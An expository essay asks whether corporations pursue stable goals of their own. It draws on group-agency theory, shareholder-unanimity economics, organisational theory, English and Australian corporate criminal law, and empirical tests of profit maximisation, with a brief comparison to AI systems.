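A board may not need universal domain, the requirement that its voting procedure work for every combination of directors' views. If an odd number of directors can be placed in a line so that, on every proposition, those in favour are all on one side of those against, the majority always agrees with the director in the middle. Majority voting then gives the board consistent judgments, because that director's judgments are consistent. But nothing guarantees that directors will line up in this way.

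A group can abandon anonymity by giving one person, or a few people, the final say. List and Pettit think many corporate bodies do this implicitly, since their directors have the authority to keep the body consistent whatever its members think, unless shareholders revolt. Within a company, a dominant chief executive could play the same role. This solution is common and effective, but it undermines the case for a separate corporate mind, because the company's judgments are then only as consistent as the chief executive's.

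Giving up completeness means leaving some questions undecided. If a group votes on k propositions and requires a majority of more than (k − 1)/k to decide each one, its judgments can't contradict one another. With three propositions, the majority must exceed two-thirds, so a board of three must be unanimous. Adams, Baker and Clark disagree about each of the defect, the danger and the recall, so they would decide nothing, and the product would stay on sale by default.

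The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, because the board settles some propositions by voting and others by inference. Moen says that List and Pettit came to see giving up systematicity as the most attractive kind of solution. The directors must agree on which propositions are premises, because a director who is sure that the product needs no recall might treat that as a premise and infer that the product cannot have a dangerous defect. If they agree, the company can hold a view that only a minority of them share and that no individual has imposed.

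### From consistent judgments to an agent

A railway timetable can be consistent without being an agent. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, requires an intentional agent to have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings based on both. The company in the recall example plausibly qualifies. Its recorded findings represent the product as defective and the defect as dangerous, its policy represents what it wants done about dangerous defects, and its officers can carry out the recall.

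List argues that we cannot explain the behaviour of some organised groups without ascribing agency to them, so the statement that Microsoft intends to increase its profits need not be shorthand for what its managers, directors or shareholders intend. If we cannot explain something without positing a property, he reasons, we have a provisional justification for believing that the property is real, which is why physicists believe in electromagnetic fields. His evidence includes economists' models of firms and political scientists' models of states, which use the same concepts of rational choice that apply to individuals. He suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human being does.

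This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an economist can follow Friedman in treating firms as if they maximised profits without believing that firms have beliefs or desires. Many economists deny that the firm is an agent at all. The comparison with physics would be closer if we could predict what companies do only by ascribing goals to them, which has to be shown for each company.

List doesn't extend the argument to every group. Workers on strike may share an intention and bring about a result together, but he still regards each worker as a separate agent. Nor does he believe in a group mind that exists independently of its members. Summarising his book with Pettit in *Group agency and social ontology*, List says that group agency has "individualistic" foundations. The company's judgments depend entirely on its members' attitudes and on how the organisation combines them. The theorem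 rules out a simpler dependence, in which we could always work out the company's view on a recall by counting the directors' views on it.

### A view of its own may not last

The company's view can thus differ from that of most of its directors on the question they are deciding. But this result concerns a single meeting, and the disagreement is about the facts, since Adams, Baker and Clark all want the company to recall dangerous products.

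Suppose Adams retires before the vote and her successor, Davis, agrees with Baker on everything. A majority now thinks the defect is harmless, so the same procedure and policy lead the company to keep selling the product. The procedure has outlasted Adams, but the judgment it produces has changed because she is no longer on the board. If Davis and Baker also care less about safety, they can outvote Clark and repeal the policy. The company would still meet List's conditions for agency at every stage, with consistent judgments and a goal to guide its actions, but the goal would be different.

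List and Pettit do give one reason to expect some continuity. A group with a purpose regularly faces questions that its earlier judgments bear on. Their example is a political party that announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier announcements limit what it can consistently say. A company that has decided to build a factory and to stop borrowing faces a similar constraint when it sets its dividend, even if several directors have since left.

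But a group can restore consistency by revising an earlier judgment, as well as by accepting what follows from it. The new directors could cancel the factory. Under List and Pettit's requirements, they can't keep both commitments and also spend the money on dividends, but the requirements don't determine which of these they must give up. A goal will last only if something, such as a clause in the charter or the preferences of the people who appoint the directors, makes it harder to abandon than the judgments that conflict with it. According to *Incorporating Purpose*, a study of purpose-driven companies, traditional corporate law does not protect a company's purpose over time.

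The recall policy shows how a goal might outlast the people who adopted it. If earlier directors wrote the policy and the present ones simply apply it, the company can still pursue the safety aim of people who left long ago. Unlike the insurer with its forgotten flood-plain rule, this company has a stated aim that its directors can check new facts against, so it comes closer to representing a goal, as the stronger sense of agency requires. But a stated aim does not explain why the directors should go on applying the policy once they no longer share that aim.

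### Group agents as AI systems on social hardware

List holds that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence. He relies on functionalism, the view in the philosophy of mind that a state counts as a belief or a goal because of what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. Agency has biological hardware in people and animals, electronic hardware in robots and, according to List, social hardware in corporations.

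In the recall decision, for example, the directors' votes are the inputs, the premise-based procedure combines them, and the instruction to the officers is the output. List points out that corporations and AI systems both gather information from several sources, need to revise their beliefs as circumstances change, and work well only if they meet standards of rationality as a whole.

List also notes that people are the parts of a group agent, but usually only design an AI system and put it into operation. A company can't act unless some of its members act, whereas a running AI system may need little or no human input, and its judgments need not change when its designers change their minds. This difference is why List needs the impossibility theorem for corporations but not for AI. Since a company's attitudes depend on those of its members, a sceptic can suspect that they are just the members'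 attitudes, and the theorem helps to answer that suspicion. Nobody would suspect that a driverless car's judgment about the road ahead is really its designers' judgment.

The comparison supports the claim that a corporation can be an artificial agent, and it explains how people could be its parts. But functionalism allows agents to differ greatly in ability, and their goals can have any content and last for any length of time. A corporation could therefore belong to the same broad category as an advanced AI system without holding its goals in the way arguments about AI risk require.

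### Responsibility and individual action

Much of the philosophical debate has been about blame. Pettit's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but according to List, nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. He calls this shortfall a responsibility gap and would close it by holding the company itself responsible. To be held responsible, the company must be able to make judgments about right and wrong and respond to them, have the information it needs to do so, and control what it does. List thinks that well-organised corporations can meet these conditions, partly through compliance departments and ethics committees. He proposes that regulators allow powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes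 settings only if they meet these conditions.

Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist, rejected corporate responsibility in *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983). In his view, someone is morally responsible for an act only if she forms the intention and carries it out through her own bodily movements. A corporation has no body. Its employees' movements bring about everything it does, and those employees are separate agents with intentions of their own. He also feared that blaming the corporation would let the guilty individuals escape. (Velasquez later considered the responsibility of AI systems as well, in work with Vikram Bhargava.)

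List's account suggests that an employee can contribute to a result without having done it in the sense that matters for responsibility. For example, a clerk who processes one form in good faith may help to cause a disaster without being answerable for it. List holds individuals responsible insofar as they knowingly carried out the company's action, authorised it or designed the organisation that produced it, and holds the company responsible as well. In principle, this answers the worry that individuals could escape responsibility, although in practice prosecutors might find it easier to fine a company than to convict a manager.

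The dispute over corporate blame matters less to whether corporations pursue goals than its prominence suggests. *Zombies Incorporated* points out that a cat can act without being a moral agent. Even if Velasquez is right about blame, a corporation could still be goal-directed in the way a cat is.

The paper's own objection is that we owe an important kind of moral concern to any agent with a psychology like ours, but do not owe it to corporations, so corporations are not agents of that sort. Its explanation is that they probably have no experiences and merely mimic agency, like the zombies of philosophical thought experiments, which behave as people do but feel nothing. This counts against some ambitious theories, including those that credit corporations with consciousness, but not against the behavioural sense of agency, because a corporation that felt nothing could still pursue profit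 despite all sorts of obstacles.

Kirk Ludwig makes a more fundamental objection, that once we have described the people involved, their intentions and the rules they accept, there is no further agent to describe. In *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017), he analyses statements about what institutions do as statements about what individuals do, including accepting and filling roles. When a chief executive signs a contract, for example, her signature counts as the corporation's because people accept rules that give her that role.

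This analysis is compatible with the discursive dilemma. The dilemma shows that Adams, Baker and Clark could reach a different decision under a different procedure without changing their opinions, so their opinions about the recall are not enough to explain the result. But Ludwig can add the procedure to his description, as a rule that the directors accept and follow. He and List could then agree on every fact about the meeting and disagree only about whether those facts amount to an additional agent. Evidence about companies could still favour one description over the other if, for example, people who knew a company's policies predicted its decisions better than people who knew its directors.

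### Directors who vote strategically

The dilemma arises only if the directors vote sincerely, and Lars Moen, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, argues that they often have reason not to.

Suppose that the board uses the premise-based procedure and that Baker and Clark care mainly about avoiding a recall. If they report their beliefs honestly, the company will recall the product. Baker therefore votes that there is no defect, although he thinks there is one, and Clark votes that the defect is harmless, although she thinks it is dangerous. Both premises now fail by two votes to one. The board's judgments are consistent, so the procedure has nothing to correct, and the majority avoids the recall.

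If instead Baker and Clark care mainly about getting their views on the premises adopted, they have no reason to misreport those views under the premise-based procedure, and the company recalls the product. If the board votes on the conclusion, they have a reason to vote insincerely for the recall, since rejecting it would force the board to give up one of the premises, and the company again recalls the product. Moen finds the same pattern when the board chooses the consistent set of answers nearest to the votes. In each case, the directors' preferences determine the result, whichever procedure the board uses. He concludes that we should explain the company's judgments by its directors' preferences and drop the idea of a group agent.

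In their 2011 book, List and Pettit suggest two ways to discourage strategic voting by leading members to prefer sincerity. Moen expects neither to work, and cites results in voting theory to show that no procedure can guarantee honest votes. Pettit has also favoured deliberation, in which members whose votes conflict discuss how to make the group's judgments consistent. Deborah Tollefsen, another defender of group agents, holds that people who deliberate this way adopt the organisation's point of view in place of their own. Moen replies that the outcome of such discussions reflects bargaining among individuals, which we can explain without mentioning a group mind.

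Moen's argument assumes that voters know how many of their colleagues will vote each way, which is realistic for a small board whose members have worked together for years. It also assumes that directors care enough about the outcome to misreport what they believe, which will vary between boards. A director who denies a known defect, for example, takes a legal risk if someone is later injured. On Moen's analysis, then, a company's independence of mind depends on the honesty of its directors, but he does not show that honest boards are rare.

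It also has an odd consequence for Moen's own position. After the insincere vote, the minutes record that the product is not defective and that the defect would be harmless, though on each point two of the three directors believe the opposite. If engineers rely on the minutes and use the same part in next year's model, anyone predicting their decision should look at the company's recorded judgment and ignore the directors' private beliefs. Moen can still explain the false record by the directors' strategy, but once the record exists, it guides the company much as a mistaken belief would guide a person.

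In *Groups as fictional agents* (2025), Moen sets out the inference he thinks has persuaded people: if few or none of a group's members hold its judgments, the judgments must belong to the group itself, and the group must have considerable control over how it forms them. The recall case supports the first part better than the second. The company may have recorded a judgment that most of its directors reject, but Baker and Clark controlled what it recorded.

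Directors who vote honestly may still lose control to whoever decides what they vote on. *Collective Agency and Positive Political Theory*, which defends the study of legislatures and parties through their individual members, argues that people who treat groups as agents overlook both this power and strategic voting. In the original recall vote, a chair who wants a recall can ask the directors about the defect and the danger, while a chair who opposes it can ask only about the recall. Adams, Baker and Clark would vote honestly under either chair, and the company would do what the chair wanted.

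## The view that the goals belong to whoever is in control

If a chair can get the decision he wants by choosing which questions the board considers, a simpler account of corporate goals may be that a corporation pursues whatever the people in control of it want, and its goals change when other people take over. In one well-known exception to this account, economists can state a firm's objective without knowing anything about the people behind it.

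### An objective that every owner shares

The American economist Irving Fisher worked out this case in *The Theory of Interest* (1930). Suppose a firm can spend $100 on a project that is certain to pay $115 in a year, and anyone can borrow or lend at 10%. The project is worth $104.55 today ($115/1.10), about $4.50 more than it costs.

A patient owner who doesn't need her $100 until next year could lend it and get back $110, but the project would give her $115. An impatient owner wants to spend everything now. If the project goes ahead, he can borrow $104.55 against the $115 and spend that today instead of $100. Both owners therefore want the project, and both would reject one that cost $100 and paid $108, since the patient owner could earn more by lending and the impatient owner could borrow only $98.18 against it.

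The firm can therefore accept every project that is worth more than it costs at the market rate of interest, without asking its owners how soon they want to spend their money. Economists call this the Fisher separation theorem. If the owners sold their shares to people with different spending plans, the new owners would want the same projects. But the theorem only describes what owners want, and the officers may do something else.

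The theorem also requires everyone to face the same interest rate. If the impatient owner had to pay 20% to borrow, he could raise only $95.83 against the project and would rather keep his $100. The patient owner would still want the project, so the firm's decision would depend on which owner was in control.

### Why owners disagree

Most projects have uncertain payoffs, so owners may disagree even if they all borrow at the same rate. In *Shareholder Unanimity*, Zierhut and Hara (2025) ask how a manager should calculate a plan's profit when markets are incomplete, so some of the firm's future output has no market price today.

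Suppose a company's current plan will pay $110 a share next year whatever the weather. A new plan, which costs the same, would pay $150 in a wet year and $80 in a dry one. One small shareholder is a farmer whose crops fail in dry years, so an extra dollar is worth most to her then. Another sells ice cream and most needs money in wet years. The table shows what each would pay today for a dollar in each kind of year. It also shows what a share is worth to each under the two plans as a result.

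| | $1 in a wet year | $1 in a dry year | Share under current plan | Share under new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 30 cents | 60 cents | $99 | $93 |
| Ice-cream seller | 60 cents | 30 cents | $99 | $114 |

They agree about the current plan, whose shares they can both trade at $99, but not about the new one. The manager has no market price for judging which of them is right about it.

Now suppose people can also buy insurance that pays $1 in a dry year and costs 45 cents. The farmer buys it until another dry-year dollar is worth only 45 cents to her, and the ice-cream seller sells it until it is worth 45 cents to him. Each then values a dollar in either kind of year at 45 cents, so the insurance market has restored their agreement, and both value the new plan at $103.50 and want the company to adopt it.

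Without such a market, economists need some other objective for the firm. Hart and Grossman (1979), in *A Theory of Competitive Equilibrium in Stock Market Economies*, proposed a weighted sum of the shareholders' valuations, assuming among other things that managers can transfer current income between shareholders. If farmers own 70% of the company and ice-cream sellers 30%, and we weight their valuations by their holdings, the new plan is worth $99.30 a share and the company should adopt it. Raising the farmers' stake to 80% lowers that value to $97.20, and the company should then reject the plan. So under this proposal, a firm's objective can change whenever its shares change hands.

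Economists have found conditions under which shareholders agree. Hart (1979), in *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies*, extended the case for agreement to incomplete markets in which each firm is negligible relative to the economy. According to *A Consistent Firm Objective When Markets are Incomplete*, every coalition of a firm's current shareholders would approve a profit-maximising plan, given certain assumptions about their preferences and control. But when Zierhut and Hara relaxed the conditions, they could construct cases in which shareholders agreed on nothing, or on something other than profit.

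Market power causes shareholders to disagree even when markets are complete. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, give the example of a General Motors shareholder who also buys cars, and so may prefer lower prices to higher profits. Suppose higher prices would add $1 billion to the company's profit and $500 to the price of a car. Someone who owned a ten-millionth of the company would gain $100 as a shareholder but pay $500 more for a car. A shareholder who works for the company may prefer higher wages, and one who also owns shares in a rival may want the two companies to compete less.

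### When owners care about harm

Hart and Zingales focus mainly on owners who care about the harm a company does. In 1970 Milton Friedman argued that an executive should run the business as its owners desire, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. Owners who care about other things, he argued, can spend their dividends on them. Hart and Zingales accept this argument for charity, since a shareholder can give money away as easily as a company can. But they think it fails when a company can prevent a harm more cheaply than its shareholders could undo it. For example, a shareholder worried about mass shootings may achieve less by donating her dividends to gun-control campaigns than Walmart could by not selling high-capacity magazines.

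In their numerical example, a company can make $150 and cause $60 worth of pollution, or make $100 and cause none. Each shareholder gives the harm a weight λ (lambda) between 0, for someone who ignores it, and 1, for someone who counts it in full. When she votes, she thinks of herself as responsible for the result, and she prefers the clean option if

100 > 150 − 60λ,

which means that λ must exceed 5/6, or about 0.83.

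If most shareholders give the harm a weight of 0.9 and the company lets them vote, it will choose the clean option. But with the same shareholders and technology, it would pollute if the founder gave the harm a weight of 0.5 and held a special class of shares that carried most of the votes. Hart and Zingales mention Google and Facebook as companies with such share arrangements. Under Friedman's principle, executives should serve the owners' desires, but the voting rules determine which owners' desires count.

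For this reason, some economists include control in their models of how firms make decisions. *Corporate control and investment decisions under uncertainty with incomplete markets*, for example, models a firm's investment as depending on its major shareholders' preferences and their power over what it produces. To predict such a firm's decisions, we would need to know who those shareholders are.

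### Contracts and coalitions

Other social scientists have argued that a firm has no goals apart from those of individuals. Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave an economic version of this argument in *Theory of the Firm* (1976), which describes the firm as a legal fiction that serves as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts among individuals such as employees, lenders, suppliers and shareholders. In their view, the firm's behaviour results from these individuals' conflicting aims, much as a market price results from many people's trades. We don't suppose that the wheat market has intentions, and Jensen and Meckling thought it was the same kind of mistake to ascribe them to a firm.

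Their theory concerns the principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to pursue your interest when you can't fully observe what they do. Suppose an owner who manages her own firm would get $800,000 worth of pleasure from a company jet that costs $1 million. While she owns the whole firm, she doesn't buy the jet. If she sells 40% of the shares, she bears only $600,000 of the cost, so she buys it. The firm now spends its money differently, even though she is still in charge and her tastes have not changed. Investors who foresee this will pay less for their shares, so she has a reason to accept limits on her spending before she sells.

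This way of thinking explains how a firm's conduct can change even when nobody's goals have. But it doesn't quite support the idea that a corporation's goals are those of whoever is in control, because bargaining among many people can produce a result that none of them wanted. The comparison with the wheat market is also imperfect because, unlike a market, a company has a board that can order it to close a factory, and it is itself a party to its contracts.

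Richard Cyert and James March also started from the premise that only people, not groups, have goals. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), they described an organisation as a coalition whose members include managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers. The members bargain over money and policy, and settle for acceptable levels of profit, sales, inventory and so on. Members' demands may conflict. The firm copes partly by attending to them one at a time, and partly through slack, which is the extra pay, staff and spending that it can afford in good years and cut in bad ones.

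For example, a furniture maker's sales staff may want full warehouses so that customers never have to wait, while its finance staff want empty ones because unsold chairs tie up cash. The firm builds up its stock after customers complain in the spring, then runs it down after its bank complains in the autumn. Each decision is a sensible response to the latest complaint, but together they do not maximise any stable combination of sales and cash. The firm resembles AI Impacts' company with three chief executives, although here nobody has been replaced.

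Cyert and March's account suggests that a corporation's objective will shift with the relative power of its members. But they also noticed that budgets and precedents preserve earlier bargains, since members rarely have time to renegotiate everything at once. If a dispute ten years ago gave the research department 8% of revenue, the department may still get 8% after everyone involved in the dispute has left. Earlier bargains therefore somewhat constrain the people now in control, who can still reopen them if they care enough.

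### Firms as reflections of their top managers

Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason's paper *Upper Echelons* (1984) argues that an organisation's strategy, and to some extent its results, reflect its top managers' values and ways of thinking. Senior managers face far more information than they can take in, and their experience influences where they look, what they notice and how they interpret it. Two managers who both want high profits may therefore make different decisions in the same situation.

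Suppose a toolmaker's sales fall for two years. A chief executive who came up through finance may see a cost problem and close a plant, while one who came up through engineering may see an ageing product and spend more on design. Values and perceptions are hard to measure, so Hambrick and Mason suggested that researchers use observable characteristics instead, such as age, education and career background. They predicted that firms with younger managers would be more inclined to take risks. They also thought that researchers could usually predict more by studying the whole top team than by studying the chief executive alone.

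If they are right, a corporation's conduct should change when its top managers do. But a correlation between managers' backgrounds and firms' strategies would not be enough to establish this, because boards choose managers. A board that has already decided to cut costs may appoint someone from finance to do it, in which case the strategy explains the manager. (Researchers have tried to separate the two by following chief executives from one firm to another.)

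The theory concerns how managers perceive a problem as well as what they want. The toolmaker's two possible chief executives could share the same goal and still choose different strategies, so a change of strategy after a new appointment need not mean a change of goal.

### Will the people inside go to any lengths?

A version of the individualist case also appears in writing on AI, in the article *Corporations vs. superintelligences* on Arbital, a website for which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI safety. The article describes a corporation's representation of its utility function as "nonexistent", and argues that its directors and employees will not go to literally any lengths to protect such a representation or to ensure the corporation's survival.

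Executives have interests of their own. An executive may pass up a profitable action because she fears personal legal liability. Governments and the public can also put pressure on her directly, whatever would be best for the corporation's earnings. Arbital gives the extreme example of a corporation that assassinates a rival's chief executive. Even if the plot succeeded, the people who took the greatest legal risks would not receive all the benefits. The article says that tobacco companies have sometimes behaved like psychopaths towards outsiders, but that their employees might still balk at a plan that would kill everyone, themselves included.

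The point about personal interests is strong, because it explains why a corporation may stop well short of what its apparent goal requires. The point about representation is weaker. No corporation stores a complete ranking of possible outcomes, but many store parts of one, such as the recall policy in the earlier example or a rule that new projects must return at least 12%. Arbital also says that corporations, like the people in them, fail to meet the conditions for expected-utility maximisation. Most of us still think people are agents, so this failure cannot by itself show that corporations are not agents.

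Some go further and argue that a corporation is no better than its chief executive at choosing actions to achieve a goal. They say the corporation gives her many more options, but people still choose among them. For example, if a company's procedures happened to make its executives comfortable, a chief executive who deliberately pursued that goal could achieve it at least as well.

Critics of this view point to trial and error. A gym chain's managers might, for example, keep changing the telephone menu and retain whichever versions lead fewer members to cancel. After enough changes, few callers get through the menu, although nobody set out to make it obstructive. A chief executive could have thought of an obstructive menu herself, but she might not have found one that worked as well. However, she or her predecessor did choose to measure cancellations. The chain's behaviour therefore still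 depends on a decision by someone in control, but it may continue for years after that person leaves, as long as her successors keep the measure.

### Whose mind counts in court

Many crimes require a mental element such as intention or dishonesty, so a criminal court trying a corporation must decide whose mind to examine. For decades, English courts generally looked for a "directing mind and will", meaning a person senior enough that the law treated their state of mind as the company's.

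The leading case was *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass*, which the House of Lords decided in 1971. In September 1969, a poster at a Tesco shop in Northwich offered washing powder at a shilling off the normal price. The reduced packets had sold out, and an assistant had refilled the shelf with packets at the normal price. The manager had not checked the shelf, though he had written "All special offers O.K." in his record book that morning. A pensioner had to pay the full price and complained. Prosecutors charged the company with giving a misleading indication of price. The company had a defence if the fault lay with "another person" and the company itself had taken all reasonable care.

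The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, decided that the manager was another person. Lord Reid reasoned that a company has no mind or hands of its own and must act through living people. When someone with sufficient authority acts as the company, "his mind is the mind of the company". This normally applies to the directors, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers, and to anyone the board has given full discretion over part of its work. Tesco's board had given no such discretion to its several hundred shop managers, who took orders through a chain of command that ran from regional directors through area controllers and branch inspectors.

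In a parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard (1971), the MP Fletcher-Cooke objected to this rule, protesting that nobody had expected a large concern to escape "simply by blaming one of its managers". The Law Commission's *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022), a paper on options for reform, reports the related criticism that small businesses are easier to convict because their directors are closer to whatever went wrong. It also describes a case against the bank Barclays in which the courts read the rule narrowly, finding that even a managing director and a financial director acting together might not be the company's directing mind if they lacked authority to do what they did.

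Parliament has since widened the range of people whose crimes count as the company's. An Act of 2023 added senior managers, but only for economic crimes such as fraud and theft, as Kingsley Napley's *Corporate criminal liability for all crime* explains. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June 2026, extends the rule to every criminal offence. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the scope of her authority, the organisation commits it too, according to Dechert's *The UK Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*, notes that a company cannot defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures to prevent the crime.

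The law firm Osborne Clarke adds in *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) that someone counts as a senior manager because of her real influence over decisions, whatever her job title. It also warns that a company can be liable for an offence committed against it. The law would then treat the manager's intention as the company's, but it would be odd to infer that the company had been trying to harm itself. This rule for assigning responsibility is therefore a poor guide to what the company tends to pursue.

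### Fault in a corporate culture

Under section 12.3 of Australia's federal criminal code, prosecutors can attribute intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company based on its culture instead of on particular people. They can do this by proving that the company had a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that it failed to maintain one that required compliance. The code defines corporate culture as "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" within the company or the relevant part of it. A court may consider whether the employee who broke the law reasonably expected that a senior manager would have approved.

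Attitudes and practices can outlast the people who started them, so this test comes closer to treating a goal as the organisation's own. The legal scholar Eric Colvin reads the section as allowing fault to lie in a company's culture even when no individual has it. The official guidance in *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, from the Attorney-General's Department, rejects his reading. Its example is a construction company that neglects safety, where a crane driver breaks the safety rules and kills a colleague. A court could convict the company of manslaughter for its negligence, but if poor safety culture could also count as an intention to kill, nothing would distinguish corporate manslaughter from corporate murder. The guidance concludes that some individual must have the intention before a court can attribute it to the company.

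On this reading, even Australian law attributes the original intention to a person, and uses the company's culture to decide whether the company shares the blame. Negligence is different, and the Law Commission thinks a court should be able to convict a corporation of collective negligence even if no individual was negligent, for instance because nobody had the job of preventing the accident. It is easier to see how an organisation could fail to do something without any individual being at fault than how it could intend something that no individual intends.

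Peters & Peters' *Hauling companies into the dock* (2022) reports that critics found the concept of corporate culture in the Australian provisions unclear, and that the provisions had not led to successful prosecutions. The Law Commission called the approach "interesting and potentially promising" but would not recommend it as a general model. Medcroft and Sagan, in *Reforming corporate criminal liability* (2023), thought the Commission had dismissed it too quickly, because models based on a company's culture or systems better reflect how modern corporations make decisions.

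Someone predicting a company's conduct could accept Medcroft and Sagan's point without accepting Colvin's. If its salespeople have paid bribes under four successive sales directors, the company's practices are a better guide to next year's conduct than the present director's intentions, although each bribe would still require someone who meant to pay it. Courts have good reason to prefer individuals because a culture is hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt, but that has little bearing on which description predicts better.

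### The limits of control

Proponents of the individualist view also have to explain why people in control often cannot do as they please. Markets are part of the reason. Hart and Zingales show how a takeover could push a company into polluting even though most of its shareholders would vote against it.

Suppose investors expect the board to choose the clean option, so the company is worth $100. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy its shares at a price that values the company at $120. He announces that if he wins a majority, he will force the remaining shareholders to sell at $110. A small shareholder knows her decision will almost certainly not affect the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible for it. If the bid fails, she will have sold at $120 and can buy back at $100. If it succeeds, she will get $120 instead of $110. She and the other shareholders sell, and the bidder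 switches to the dirty option and makes $30.

A bidder with the opposite values would have to pay at least $150 for a polluting company to turn it into one that makes $100. Takeovers therefore favour controllers who care about money, which Hart and Zingales call "amoral drift". They add that this drift is probably weaker in the United States than it used to be, because court decisions have made it hard to threaten the remaining shareholders with a much lower price, and takeover defences now often force a bidder to win a vote first.

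The shareholders in this example have the same preferences whether they vote or sell, but the outcome differs. To predict it, we would need to know the rules as well as the preferences, as with the three directors and the recall.

Competition also limits control, but it can make shareholders more willing to prevent harm. Suppose the company can make 25 units, each of which costs $6 by the dirty method and $8 by the clean one. At a price of $12, it makes the original profit of $150 by the dirty method or $100 by the clean one. If competitors push the price down to $7, the clean method loses money, so the shareholders must either pollute and make $25 or close the company. Preventing $60 worth of harm now costs them $25 instead of $50. Any shareholder who gives the harm a weight above 5/12, or about 0.42, will vote to close. Hart and Zingales conclude that the common claim that competition drives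 out good behaviour needs qualification. However, their model leaves out managers and workers, who may care more about keeping the company open than about either profit or pollution.

Hambrick himself came to emphasise such limits. In 1987 he and Sydney Finkelstein argued that top managers matter more where they have more discretion, which depends on their industry, organisation and abilities. The head of a regulated water company, for instance, has fewer options than the head of a film studio. On this view, how much a corporation reflects its officers rather than its circumstances varies from case to case.

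Officers sometimes exaggerate the limits on them. When Martin Shkreli was chief executive of the drug company Turing, he raised the price of the medicine Daraprim fifty-fold and claimed that Delaware law obliged him to maximise his shareholders' return. Hart and Zingales think he was wrong, because he could safely have kept the price down by citing the damage to the company's reputation. Courts rarely overrule a board's business judgment unless the directors have enriched themselves. Shkreli was presenting his own choice as something the corporation had to do.

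In other cases it is hard to find a person who made the choice. Hart and Zingales point out that a founder can leave a large block of shares to a charitable foundation and choose its first board, and give the Carlsberg Foundation as an example. Such a foundation may go on influencing the company long after the founder has died and the whole first board has gone. If we then say the company's goals belong to whoever controls it, we have attributed them to another organisation, whose goals need explaining in the same way.

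## Do corporations in fact optimise?

We can ask how well a corporation's choices serve its goal, whether its market, its procedures or its controlling shareholder sets that goal. Profit is the obvious outcome to specify before testing. Economists test whether a firm maximises profit by comparing its choices with one another, or by comparing what it earned with what it could have earned. They don't need to know what any manager was thinking.

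### A test that uses only prices and quantities

A firm that maximises profit should never do worse than it would have done by repeating a plan from another date. Varian (1984), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Production Analysis*, turned this idea into a test of a firm's records. Economists call the condition the weak axiom of profit maximisation. Let p_t stand for the prices at date t and y_t for the plan the firm chose then, counting outputs as positive and inputs as negative, so that p_t · y_t is its profit. For any two dates s and t, a maximiser's records must satisfy

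p_t · y_t ≥ p_t · y_s.

Suppose each unit of a firm's output always sells for 10. When each unit of input costs 4, the firm makes 5 units of output from 6 units of input. When the input price rises to 8, it makes 6 units of output from 8 units of input. The table shows what each plan would earn at each price.

| | Old plan: 5 units from 6 | New plan: 6 units from 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Input costs 4 | 50 − 24 = 26 | 60 − 32 = 28 |
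| Input costs 8 | 50 − 48 = 2 | 60 − 64 = −4 |

After the price rise the firm loses 4, though its old plan would have earned 2. It also chose the less profitable plan before the price rise, but it may not yet have known how to make 6 units of output from 8 of input. Ignorance can't explain the later choice, because the firm had already carried out the old plan. The firm bought more of an input when the only change was that the input had become more expensive, and adding the inequalities for the two dates shows that a profit maximiser never does this.

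Varian also proved the converse: if a firm's records contain no violations, we can describe a technology under which all its choices maximised profit. A firm can achieve this as-if optimisation without trying to maximise profit. One that followed the same plan every year would always pass, because the test would only compare that plan with itself. A firm could also pass if there were a much better plan that it had never tried. The test also assumes that the firm can't influence prices, so a monopolist that holds back output to keep its price up may fail even while maximising its profit.

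Farms suit the test because no single farm can move the price of wheat. Zereyesus, Featherstone and Langemeier found that every farm in their sample violated the exact form of the axiom (*Farm level Non parametric Analysis of Profit Maximization Behavior with Measurement Error*). But the exact form allows for no mistakes in the records. If the firm in the example really used 7 units of input after the price rise but its bookkeeper wrote down 8, it made a profit of 4, which is more than it would have made under its old plan. Zereyesus and colleagues therefore also calculated how large the errors would have to be to reconcile the data with profit maximisation.

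Featherstone et al. (1995) describe earlier work that found data from American farming regions between 1939 and 1982 to be inconsistent with profit maximisation. That test also assumed that technology never got worse and had a convenient mathematical shape, so the inconsistency may be due to a false assumption about technology rather than a failure to maximise profit. Results from farms are also weak evidence about large corporations with boards and salaried officers.

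### Bidding to supply electricity

Economists can measure how far a firm falls short of optimising if they know its costs as well as its choices. *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions* (Hortaçsu and Puller, 2008) uses data on both for electricity companies in Texas. Firms there sold most electricity under contracts agreed in advance, but supply and demand never match exactly, so the grid operator ran auctions to settle the difference, which was about 2–5% of the energy. Each firm stated how much more or less power it would generate at each price, and everyone traded at the price that balanced the market.

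Hortaçsu and Puller studied the auctions for 6:00 to 6:15 on weekday evenings from September 2001 to January 2003, leaving out times when congested power lines split the state into separate markets. For each firm, they subtracted its rivals' offers from total demand to find how much it could have sold at each price. They combined this with the running costs of its power stations to calculate its most profitable offer. They then scored the firm on a scale where 0% was the profit from staying out of the auction and 100% was the profit from the best offer. Some of the results were:

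| Firm | Best possible gain, $ per hour | Actual gain, $ per hour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | 4,333 | 3,422 | 79% |
| City of Bryan | 488 | 221 | 45% |
| TXU | 3,159 | 1,243 | 39% |
| Calpine | 2,214 | 820 | 37% |
| Denton Municipal Electric | 31 | 11 | 35% |
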